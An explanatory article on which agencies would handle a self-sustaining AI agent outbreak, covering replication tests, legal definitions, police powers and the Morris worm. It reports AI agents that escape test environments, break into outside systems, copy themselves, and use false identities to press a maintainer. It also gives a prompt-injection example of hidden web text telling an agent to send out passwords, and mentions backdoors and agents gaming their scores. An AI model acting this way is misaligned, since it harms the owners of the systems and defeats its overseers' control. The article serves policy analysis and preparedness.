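# Which government agency would take charge of an AI agent outbreak

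## What is an AI agent outbreak, and which agencies could claim it?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. An AI agent outbreak is a population of such agents that keeps itself running and spreads across computers with no operator in control. Governments have no agency dedicated to such outbreaks, but an outbreak would fall partly within the work of police forces that pursue computer criminals, cyber-defence and intelligence agencies that deal with attacks on networks, and newer AI regulators and testing institutes. One of these would become the lead agency, which directs the government's response and speaks for it. The choice may depend on what officials call the event in its first days.

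### What sets an outbreak apart

A population of agents needs four abilities to keep itself going: obtaining money and computing power, copying out a model's weights (its trained parameters), setting up the copy on a new computer, and staying there for a long time. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues separated these abilities in a 2025 set of tests called RepliBench. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, which published the work, reported that the models of 2025 were good at obtaining computing power but poor at setting up copies and staying on the machines. With an open-weight model, agents have almost no need to copy out the weights, because anyone can download them.

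An AI agent outbreak would differ from a conventional computer worm in how the software gets into the next machine. Both can spread with nobody steering them, but a worm carries attacks that its author wrote in advance, whereas an agent could examine an unfamiliar machine and work out an attack on the spot. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, draws the comparison with Mirai, the malicious software behind widespread internet outages in 2016. Mirai ran on routers and cameras with different chips, but a person had to at least recompile the code for each new type of chip. Bailey expects AI to take over that work and so change how much effort attack and defence take, without producing new kinds of attack.

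He also objects to the term "self-replicating". When a model is too large for one device, several devices must each hold a piece, and most of the machines would carry only a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. If he is right, one "copy" in an outbreak could be a cluster of machines, and infected computers could far outnumber working agents.

A botnet is a set of computers that malicious software has taken over and that someone, usually a criminal, directs together. The operator needs a channel to send orders, and investigators can cut that channel or try to find the person using it. In an agent outbreak, the copies might still exchange messages, but no person would be giving the orders. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. In November 2026 Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malicious software, described an agent that had broken into a European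 telecoms provider and 13 affiliated companies, according to Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*. The unidentified operator mostly checked progress and set the next objective, and some of the messages were just two words telling the agent to carry on. Malbear's founder said the agent was not rogue, since it did exactly what its operator had set it up to do. But an operator who does so little could stop giving orders altogether, and the victims' logs might look the same for some time.

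An outbreak has no owner who can account for the agents and control them, whereas an agent that exceeds its task still does. The best-known example of the second kind is the OpenAI agents that left a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI came forward, explained what had happened and began to tighten its controls, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*.

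### Has one happened?

No public report up to early December 2026 appears to document a self-sustaining outbreak. Agents have copied themselves in a laboratory, and agents have reached real targets without instructions to do so, but nobody has yet seen the two together.

The laboratory half is mainly the work of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which published its tests on 12 October. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the researchers used fifteen cheap, unbranded Android television boxes and open-weight models of up to 30 billion parameters. They divided self-replication into finding a target, gaining the right to run code on it, transferring the model, getting it to run, and repeating the process from there. Each box had only 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory, so the team split one of the larger models across all fifteen. A smaller model set itself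 up on eight of nine classes of hardware, and its success rate at that step rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when it passed notes from one generation to the next. Only one model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole cycle, on emulated devices with an entry port that required no password. Anthropic concedes that it has not shown a replicator spreading among real consumer devices.

Reactions split on how much this means. Anthropic projected that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario reasonable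 to consider after the year's incidents, but said only that its likelihood was above zero and short of certain. Martin's objection is fair about the televisions, because the tests left out the hardest part, getting into machines whose owners have secured them.

The closest evidence comes from the incidents of 2026, which partly fill that gap. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October. In these cases, agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing, and about half the cases reached an outside party. The cases vary in seriousness. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a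 misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The models attacked real systems while treating them as part of the exercise, which falls well short of an escape. None of the agents in the roughly 30 cases went on to keep themselves running on computers they had found for themselves.

A lack of reports is weak evidence that no outbreak is under way. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for incidents and reported three; it found a fourth, dating from January, only after it came across more transcripts in August. Anthropic was searching its own records, and there may be no such records for agents on the open internet. *Incident Investigations*, a public log of agent activity kept by the AI research organisation Transluce, includes an October entry on what may be an agent searching old newspapers across five archives, with the note "Model and operator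 unknown". The searches look harmless, but they show that outsiders can notice what seems to be an agent and still not know whose it is.

### Three labels and the agencies behind them

Officials would probably call an outbreak a "botnet", a "cyberattack" or an "AI failure". "Botnet" suggests a criminal operator who profits from other people's computers. "Cyberattack" suggests an adversary, possibly a foreign state, and victims who need defending. "AI failure" suggests that a model did something its makers or users did not intend, and that controls should have stopped it. An outbreak could fit all three terms, and experts already use different words. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September of "a persistent botnet", though he meant a danger from the AI itself. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Geo News that he feared a "worm".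 Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) rejects another popular word, "rogue", because it anthropomorphizes AI and hides the issues that matter.

The table shows where each label would lead in four jurisdictions.

| | Botnet | Cyberattack | AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FBI: investigates federal crimes, including computer intrusions | FBI; CISA: helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators protect their networks; NSA: gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects national-security systems | CAISSI: tests advanced models and writes voluntary guidance |
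| European Union | Europol: supports the national police forces, which make the arrests | Europol; national response teams: handle incidents in each country; ENISA: advises and helps them cooperate; national intelligence services: trace foreign operations | AI Office: supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models |
| United Kingdom | National Crime Agency: pursues serious and organised crime | National Crime Agency; National Cyber Security Centre: advises and supports victims; GCHQ, its parent body: gathers signals intelligence | AI Security Institute: tests advanced models, without a regulator's powers |
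| Australia | Australian Federal Police: investigates federal crimes, including cybercrime | Australian Federal Police; Australian Signals Directorate: combines foreign signals intelligence with national cyber defence | AI Safety Institute: tests advanced AI and advises government |

If an AI agent outbreak is treated as a cyberattack, several agencies could claim it at once. The police would investigate the break-in as a crime, the cyber-defence agency would help close the breach, and until the culprit is known, the intelligence services may want to trace it as a possible foreign operation. Countries organise these functions differently. Australia keeps intelligence and cyber defence in one agency, and Britain's cyber-defence centre is part of its signals-intelligence agency, while the United States divides the work between CISA and the NSA. Including the police, a cyberattack could therefore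 involve two national agencies in Australia and three in the United States.

The label "AI failure" also leads to agencies that don't specialize in AI. In October 2026, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. US executive agencies have used "super intelligence" to mean AI since an executive order of 29 September, with no technical threshold. The guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises its operator's controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies can voluntarily report control incidents to CAISSI and the NSA, but must still send CISA any cybersecurity reports the law requires. The NSA therefore has a role under two of the three labels.

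Labelling an outbreak an AI incident also leaves it unclear when anyone should act. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. An official who is unsure what to call an outbreak has a practical reason to prefer one of the older labels, because police and cyber-defence agencies already handle cases under those labels every day.

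### The example outbreak

The following case is invented. About 2,000 servers in three countries, some rented and some hijacked, run copies of an altered open-weight model. The copies pay for their computing through fraud. Nobody knows who first launched them, and nobody can prove that anyone directs them now.

Altering the model would be the easy part of this scenario. Chris Canal, who runs the AI testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that practically any published method for removing a model's safeguards works. Servers would also give the copies far more computing power than household devices. Anthropic estimated that a network the size of Kimwolf, a botnet of hijacked television boxes, could hold about 133,000 copies of a model but would have the combined power of at most 40 or so high-end graphics processors, Centrum.cz reports. That is more than 3,000 copies per processor. It is doubtful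 that the copies could persist, which the models of 2025 struggled to do, because the owners and hosting companies of the 2,000 servers would want them back.

The first person to deal with the example outbreak would probably work on the abuse desk of a hosting company, the team that handles complaints about customers. A bank disputes a payment, and the card turns out to be stolen. Other accounts have similar sign-up details. Someone outside the company complains that one of the rented servers has been trying passwords on their machine. The servers' processors have been busy day and night, and the disks hold a large model file and some scripts.

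A copied model would be hard to detect by its file size at a hosting company. A model of 30 billion parameters at two bytes each fills only 60 gigabytes, and honest customers download files that large too. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argue that copying a larger model, at hundreds of gigabytes, would create suspicious traffic on a monitored company network.

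Familiar kinds of crime could also explain everything the abuse desk sees. Thieves already steal computing power to run language models and resell the access. The security firm Mandiant has handled cases where the fraudulent bills passed $100,000 a day, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. Criminals also run agents that attack with little supervision. In September 2026, one operator gave a group of agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and told them to gain control of a machine. The agents failed for nearly a day before they found an unknown flaw in a medical-imaging program and got in, as Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes. Amazon's investigators learned there was an operator because they found an unprotected server that still held the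 prompts.

The abuse desk that labels the case "fraud" or "botnet" is making a sensible guess, and it would usually be right. Finding no prompts would not disprove that guess, since the operator might have deleted them or might be waiting. Better evidence against it would be the same altered model on servers at other companies and in other countries, new copies appearing after each suspension, and weeks without outside instructions. But one hosting company sees only its own share of the 2,000 servers. It will also want to cancel the accounts and wipe the machines for the next customer, which would destroy the model file and any notes the copies had left.

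The first person to label the incident may therefore have seen only a small part of the evidence and have no reason to suspect there is more. That label can determine which causes are investigated and which remedies are considered. This happens if police who are told the incident is a botnet look only for a criminal and his servers and never ask how the model came to behave as it did, or if an AI institute studies the model while nobody traces the money. The label matters much less if the first agency soon finds evidence that doesn't fit it and brings in the others.

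## How do official definitions sort the event?

The first agency to hear of an AI agent outbreak may be the one named in a reporting law. Cybersecurity law defines an incident by what happened to a computer or its data, so it covers an outbreak from the first hijacked server. The newer AI definitions depend on facts that take longer to establish, such as whether anyone instructed the agents, how much harm followed and whose model it was. This favours the cyber-defence agencies in the first days, even if everyone involved suspects an AI problem.

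### What counts as a cybersecurity incident

US federal law defines an "incident" as an event that jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or that violates a law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy (44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(2)). An imminent danger of either also counts.

Neither test requires a hacker or a motive. In the example outbreak, a hijacked server meets the first test because the copies use it without authority. A server rented with a stolen card is a less obvious case, since the hosting company agreed to the rental, but the payment is a crime and the agents almost certainly breach the company's terms of use. The abuse desk could classify both cases as incidents on the first day without knowing a model was involved.

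The duty to report is much narrower than the definition. The statute governs federal agencies, and CISA's guidelines give civilian agencies one hour to notify CISA once their security teams identify a possible compromise. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, is NIST's general guidance for organisations of every kind, and following it is voluntary. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to tell CISA about a substantial incident, but that duty starts only with a final rule from CISA. In 2025, CISA postponed the rule to May 2026.

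Hosting companies face stricter deadlines in the EU. The NIS2 directive, which member states apply through national laws, requires cloud and data-centre companies to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They send the warning to the national response team or another designated authority and must state, where applicable, whether they suspect an unlawful or malicious act.

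In Australia, operators of critical infrastructure, including some data-storage businesses, have 12 hours to tell the Australian Signals Directorate about an incident with a significant impact, and 72 hours for less serious ones. Britain's 2018 regulations require cloud companies to report incidents to the Information Commissioner, the data-protection regulator, within 72 hours. A bill introduced in November 2025 proposed requiring a first notice within 24 hours.

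### What counts as a control incident

In the October 2026 document from NIST, NSA and CISA, a control incident requires "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's "policies, controls, or security measures". These may be explicit or implicit, but their purpose must be to set the limits of the task or maintain human oversight. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

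According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. The document's examples include agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation, none of which requires breaking into a computer.

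This contrast has exceptions. An unauthorised payment could still breach a company's acceptable-use policy and so meet the second test in the statute. The agencies also accept that one event can fit both definitions when an agent compromises someone else's system. In the example outbreak, every hijacked server is first a target and then becomes a source once a copy of the agent is running on it.

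The other distinction is between instructed and uninstructed actions. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore count two kinds of hidden manipulation as instruction, even if the agent does exactly what a control incident would involve. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page, email or file that the agent later reads and obeys. With a backdoor, someone trains the model to behave normally until it meets a particular trigger.

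Separating these cases makes sense because investigators would look for the adversary if an adversary's message had prompted the action, but would examine the agent's training, task and limits if it had acted uninstructed. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* illustrates the second kind with tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. In July 2026, agents working on a cybersecurity challenge took unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. No outsider had told the agents to do any of this, and they were pursuing an approved goal by unapproved means. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the result is not a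 failure rate for ordinary products.

Any legally required cybersecurity report comes first. The voluntary report to CAISSI and the NSA follows, and it can also cover a near-miss. It should focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, so CISA may learn what happened to a system while CAISSI and the NSA learn why an agent did it.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at NIST's May 2026 workshop, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. This arrangement falls somewhere between the two, because the October document names the authorities but cannot make anyone notify them. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours,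 according to The Vanguard USA. The National Law Review expects the new definitions to have effects even without a reporting requirement, through contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

### What the AI laws require

The European, Californian and New York laws start from harm and place the duty to report on the companies that make AI.

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not depend on whether the system was following instructions, so a criminal's agent and a malfunctioning one could both cause a serious incident.

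Under the EU's AI Act, two groups must report a serious incident. Article 55 covers the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 73 covers the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The EU has postponed the main high-risk rules, so for now the Article 55 duty matters more. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also accept fixed reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights.

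California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
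- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must also accept reports from the public, so a hosting company can file one even though it has no duty to.

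New York's RAISE Act has moved towards California's wording. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a frontier model acting on its own, "other than at the request of a user", if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This was close to the later idea of an uninstructed action. Amendments in 2026 added a "critical safety incident" modelled on California's, with a shorter deadline.

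| Definition | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cybersecurity incident | Federal civilian agencies | CISA | 1 hour after identifying a possible compromise | In force |
| US control incident | Companies that choose to | CAISSI and the NSA | No legal deadline | Voluntary |
| EU serious incident: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Makers of the models | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
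| EU serious incident: high-risk systems | Makers of the systems | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Main high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California critical safety incident | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
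| New York critical safety incident | Developers of frontier models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |

The computing thresholds matter for an outbreak because small models are the easiest to copy and run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token (a fragment of text). A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would need about 5.4 × 10^24 operations, around half the EU threshold and a twentieth of California's. An outbreak of such a model might do real damage without any company having to report it under these laws. The European Commission can designate smaller models as systemic risks, but only individually.

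### Four cases

The table applies the definitions to four cases, using only what would probably be known at the start.

| Case | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? | Serious or critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent hijacked by a hidden instruction | Yes, once it endangers data or a system | No | Only if grave harm follows |
| An agent launched for fraud that goes on after its launcher leaves | Yes | Probably not | Only if grave harm follows |
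| An open-weight model altered by a stranger | Yes, once someone uses it against a system | Depends on the alteration | Depends on the harm and the original model |
| The example outbreak | Yes | Unknown | Unlikely on the first facts |

Suppose a company's purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page, and hidden text on the page tells it to send the company's passwords to an outside address. If the agent obeys, this is a cybersecurity incident and, under the October document, an instructed action. To establish that the action was instructed, investigators need a record of what the agent read. Without the hidden text, the theft looks like an uninstructed action, and the attacker may already have changed the page. The news site ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the May workshop doubted whether ordinary network monitoring would capture a prompt injection like this one. Rerunning the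 agent may not show what happened either, since AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions.

The fraud agent is harder to classify. Its launcher told it to make money from stolen cards, then was arrested, lost interest or died, and the agent carried on. The victims have suffered a cybersecurity incident whether or not anyone still controls the agent. Whether it is also a control incident would depend on the launcher's exact instructions. If he told the agent to keep itself running and copy itself to new machines, everything it has done since follows from that order. If he told it to stop after a week and it disabled the timer, it has taken an uninstructed action against one of his controls. Investigators may have the agent's notes but not his original prompt, and they may not know that he is gone.

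The definition of a control incident may not cover every AI agent outbreak. An outbreak has no operator in control, but a control incident requires that nobody directed the agents' actions. If someone deliberately ordered a population of agents to spread and no one can now stop it, that is an outbreak but may never be a control incident. The October document was written with developers and testers in mind, and they are normally still there when something goes wrong.

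When an incident involves an altered open-weight model, the label depends on how the model was altered. Suppose a stranger downloads a model, retrains it and publishes the result, and a small business runs it as an agent, which then breaks into another company's network. If the stranger planted a trigger that caused the break-in, the model was backdoored and the action counts as instructed. If the stranger only removed the model's refusals, and the agent broke in because that was a convenient way to finish its task, the business may have had a control incident. The two model files could look much alike, and finding a trigger may take much longer than the first reporting deadline allows.

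Reporting duties under the AI laws also depend on whose model it is. European Commission guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new maker only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the original maker could still have to report the incident if the model carries systemic risk and the harm is serious enough. California requires developers to report incidents involving their own frontier models, but it is unclear from the law's text whether a copy that a stranger has altered still counts as the developer's own.

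In the example outbreak, investigators could probably identify the original model fairly soon by comparing the file with published ones, but they would not know who modified it, who launched the first copy, what it was told to do or whether anyone still sends it orders. The servers would look the same whether the copies had escaped from a company's test or a criminal had launched them. An escape would be a control incident, and the company should have the records to prove it. A launch by a criminal would probably be an instructed fraud.

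On the facts given, nobody has died and losses are far below $1 billion, which rules out most of California's definition. Its fourth category, deception of the developer, hardly fits copies that the developer has never monitored. The EU definition is broader, since theft of personal data might breach rules that protect fundamental rights, and large losses might count as serious harm to property. But a report under Article 55 would have to come from a model maker, which may not know about the outbreak. Only the cybersecurity definition clearly applies from the start, and the owners and hosts of the servers are best placed to use it.

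### NIST's plan for two kinds of guidance

NIST is considering another way to divide these events, which would depend less on who gave the instructions. At a workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories. In the first, the AI is the object, and someone compromises its security, for example through prompt injection, poisoned training data or theft of the model. In the second, the AI is the subject, and its use or malfunction causes harm. This category includes both a state that uses AI accounts to run hacking operations and an agent that cheats on the measure used to score it.

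The presentation *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) included cases where AI is a victim or target in the working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, but excluded cases where AI helps an attacker deceive people. By that reasoning, prompt injection would fall within the definition and the fraud agent would fall outside it. The altered model could fall within or outside it, because Raunak and Cihon list tampering with the supply of models as an attack on AI, and training an uncensored version of a model as misuse.

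NIST published the results of the workshop as Internal Report 8621. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists an update of the agency's incident-response guide as future work. According to MeriTalk, the guide might be split in two. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The plan sets no deadlines.

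Part B would suit the example outbreak better than the October definition does. It would include both a criminal's fraud and an agent's uninstructed actions, so responders could begin before they knew which had occurred. Part B is also less certain than Part A. If NIST finishes only Part A, its main guide will cover attacks on AI systems in detail and leave attacks by AI systems to general cybersecurity advice and the October document.

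### Can anyone apply the October definition in time?

Critics of the October document doubt that responders can tell an instructed action from an uninstructed one when they have to file a report. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article that BeyondTrust, an identity-security company, sponsored on the website BleepingComputer. The article argues that an agent's intent is often unknown when an incident happens. Investigators have an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions, so they first need to establish whose credentials the agent used. In those records, a misled agent looks like a hijacked account working unusually fast. BeyondTrust's emphasis on credentials should be discounted somewhat because it sells tools for managing them, but the practical point holds for the cases above.

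The agencies' wording partly answers this, because it depends on whether someone directed the action, not on what the agent intended. A developer that has kept the prompts and the agent's full record of actions can often find out. It can also report the cybersecurity incident first and explain it later. Eurasia Review proposes a short standard record of the agent's assignment, the limit it crossed, the evidence and the effects, which would keep what people observed separate from their theories about the agent's intent. Even with these measures, a hosting company may lack the records needed to tell whether someone directed the agent.

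The document's main audience also excludes the victims of these incidents. It is primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although the agencies add that it may apply to those who deploy them. A Mitiga co-founder objects in TechRadar that none of the outside organisations hit between July and October was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Some also learned of the incidents late. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government system, close to the 90 days after which many companies delete their logs.

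The document does provide for victims indirectly, by instructing developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target. Victims can also use the older route of reporting the event to CISA and the police as an intrusion, as the Mitiga co-founder advises. Later phases of the NIST guidance could address agents further, according to ExecutiveGov. In an outbreak, though, developers can notify victims only if they know the agents are their own. The example outbreak may have no such developer, and the victims' reports would reach CISA and the police as break-ins and fraud.

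## What happens if the police treat it as a crime?

If the police led the response to an AI agent outbreak, they would start from the break-ins and the stolen cards and look for someone to charge. They have strong powers to trace people, follow money and seize servers, and could use most of them before anyone knew an AI model was involved. Proving a crime would be harder, because the main US statute punishes people only for acts they committed knowingly or intentionally, and it is possible that nobody intended the break-ins.

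### From complaint to arrest

A case usually begins when a victim complains. Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it first detected the intrusion of July 2026, and OpenAI identified its models as the source a few days later, according to Above the Law. The FBI leads US investigations of cyberattacks and intrusions, according to FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic’s Mythos as a law enforcement challenge*. The Secret Service can investigate the same offences and has long pursued payment fraud. In the example outbreak, the FBI might open a case about hijacked servers while the Secret Service opened one about stolen cards, and it could take either agency some time to notice that the same software was behind both.

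The police then try to establish who is behind the event, which investigators call attribution. A subpoena is enough to get an account's basic records, such as the customer's name, payment details and login addresses. The police generally need a search warrant to read what is on a server, and a judge will grant one only if there is probable cause to believe the server holds evidence of a crime. In the meantime, they can require a hosting company to preserve its records for 90 days under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), and can extend this for another 90. This could be their most useful power in the example outbreak, because the company would otherwise wipe the disks.

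Police often identify suspects through their mistakes, such as using an email address twice or paying from a personal account. The skill an attack requires can also narrow the search, since few people can find and exploit an unknown flaw. FedScoop points out that the list of suspects grows when anyone can get a model that can do this.

Once prosecutors have a suspect, they file charges, and the police arrest him or ask another country to extradite him. If the suspect is out of reach, the police can still carry out a takedown, a coordinated operation to seize or disable the servers, domains and accounts that a malicious network depends on. In *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, Argentieri says the Justice Department's 2024 cybercrime strategy lists seizures alongside prosecutions as ways to disrupt crime.

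### What the defendant must have known or intended

Prosecutors would probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030. Berris (2020), writing for the Congressional Research Service, counts seven categories of prohibited conduct, from obtaining national-security secrets to trafficking in passwords. The offences most relevant to an outbreak require prosecutors to prove different states of mind.

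Just Security explains that a person acts knowingly if he is aware of the facts that make his conduct criminal, even if he does not know it is illegal. He acts intentionally if the act or result is his purpose. He acts recklessly if he is aware of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. The table lists the offences from the text of the Act in GovInfo's *Title 18*.

| Offence | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the result | Longest prison term for a first offence |
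|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2): obtaining information | Intentional | None specified | 1 year; 5 years if, for example, it was for financial gain |
| (a)(4): fraud | Knowing, with intent to defraud | Must further the fraud and obtain something of value | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A): sending harmful code | No access required, but the defendant must knowingly send a program or command | Intentional damage | 10 years |
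| (a)(5)(B): reckless damage | Intentional | Reckless | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C): other damage | Intentional | None specified, but there must be both damage and loss | 1 year |

The 10-year and 5-year terms for damage apply only if the offence caused one of six listed harms. These include losses of $5,000 within a year and damage to ten computers, so the example outbreak would easily qualify. Causing death or serious injury can lead to longer sentences. The Act also covers computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce or communications.

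The Act applies to a "person", which includes companies and any "legal or other entity". A court would have to read those words very broadly to include an AI agent, and it could not imprison one. Prosecutors therefore need a human or an organisation with the required state of mind.

The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company might be liable for recklessness if it deliberately disabled a capable model's safeguards and ran it on a system with a route to the internet. But subsection (a)(5)(B) allows recklessness only about the damage, and the access must still be intentional. A developer who carelessly believed that a test was sealed off may have been reckless about the whole experiment without intending to enter anyone's computer. Prosecutors would have to persuade a court that telling a model to hack a test system amounts to intending the other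 break-ins that follow.

Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, says in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* that an AI agent's intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". An agent may write out a plan to break into a company and then carry it out, which would be good evidence of intent if a person did it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) argues that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. But US law generally finds a company's criminal intent in the people who act for it. If an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, the company can be guilty too. Lawyers also call such an employee the company's "agent", but they mean a person who can be guilty of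 the crime himself.

Criminal liability may depend on what the user asked the agent to do. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, treats an agent as a tool if its user told it to hack. If the instructions were vague, a court might ask whether the user could have foreseen the break-in. A company that deliberately avoided learning how its agents got results could be wilfully blind, which courts can treat as knowledge. If nobody could have anticipated the break-in, intent would be hard to prove unless the company had ignored warnings, disabled controls or given the agent excessive permissions. The firm assumes that the model had no similar incidents before. After the incidents of 2026, developers would find it harder to claim that they could not have anticipated a break-in.

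No court had ruled on criminal liability for autonomous hacking under the Act when the two law firms wrote, but a civil case gives some indication of how one might. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser kept entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts after Amazon had withdrawn permission. The judge issued a preliminary injunction without asking whether a human had directed each visit. As of July, the order was on hold during an appeal. The case is only partly comparable to an outbreak, because Perplexity was still running its product and knew that Amazon objected.

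Victims can sue under the Act, but not for negligent software design. In September 2026 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law instead. It asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

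Prosecutors elsewhere would face a similar problem. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, they can rely on recklessness about damage, but they must prove the defendant knew that the act was unauthorised. Australia's Criminal Code has a comparable rule for altering data. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional attacks but does not require them to punish reckless ones.

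### The Morris worm

The closest legal precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), a Second Circuit appeal ruling in a case about a worm that spread much further than its author intended. Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell in the autumn of 1988. He wrote the worm to show how weak security was on the internet, which then linked universities, government bodies and military sites.

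The worm could get into a computer by exploiting a bug in a mail program or in a program for looking up other users, by passing between machines that trusted each other, or by guessing passwords. Morris wanted it to use little computing time and go unnoticed, so he tried to avoid putting several copies on the same machine. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy and was supposed to move on if it did.

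Morris worried that other programmers would protect their machines by programming them to falsely answer yes, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes. He underestimated how often the copies would send this query. At that rate, an infected machine that received 70 such queries in an hour would gain ten more copies. Shutting down a machine removed its copies, but this typically happened only every week or two.

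Morris released the worm on 2 November from a computer at MIT to hide its origin. Many machines around the country crashed or stopped responding. The commonly cited figure of 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of the network, was a rough guess at the time. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but it arrived too late because the network was clogged. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

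Morris was identified within days because a friend let slip his initials to the *New York Times*. A jury convicted him in 1990. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

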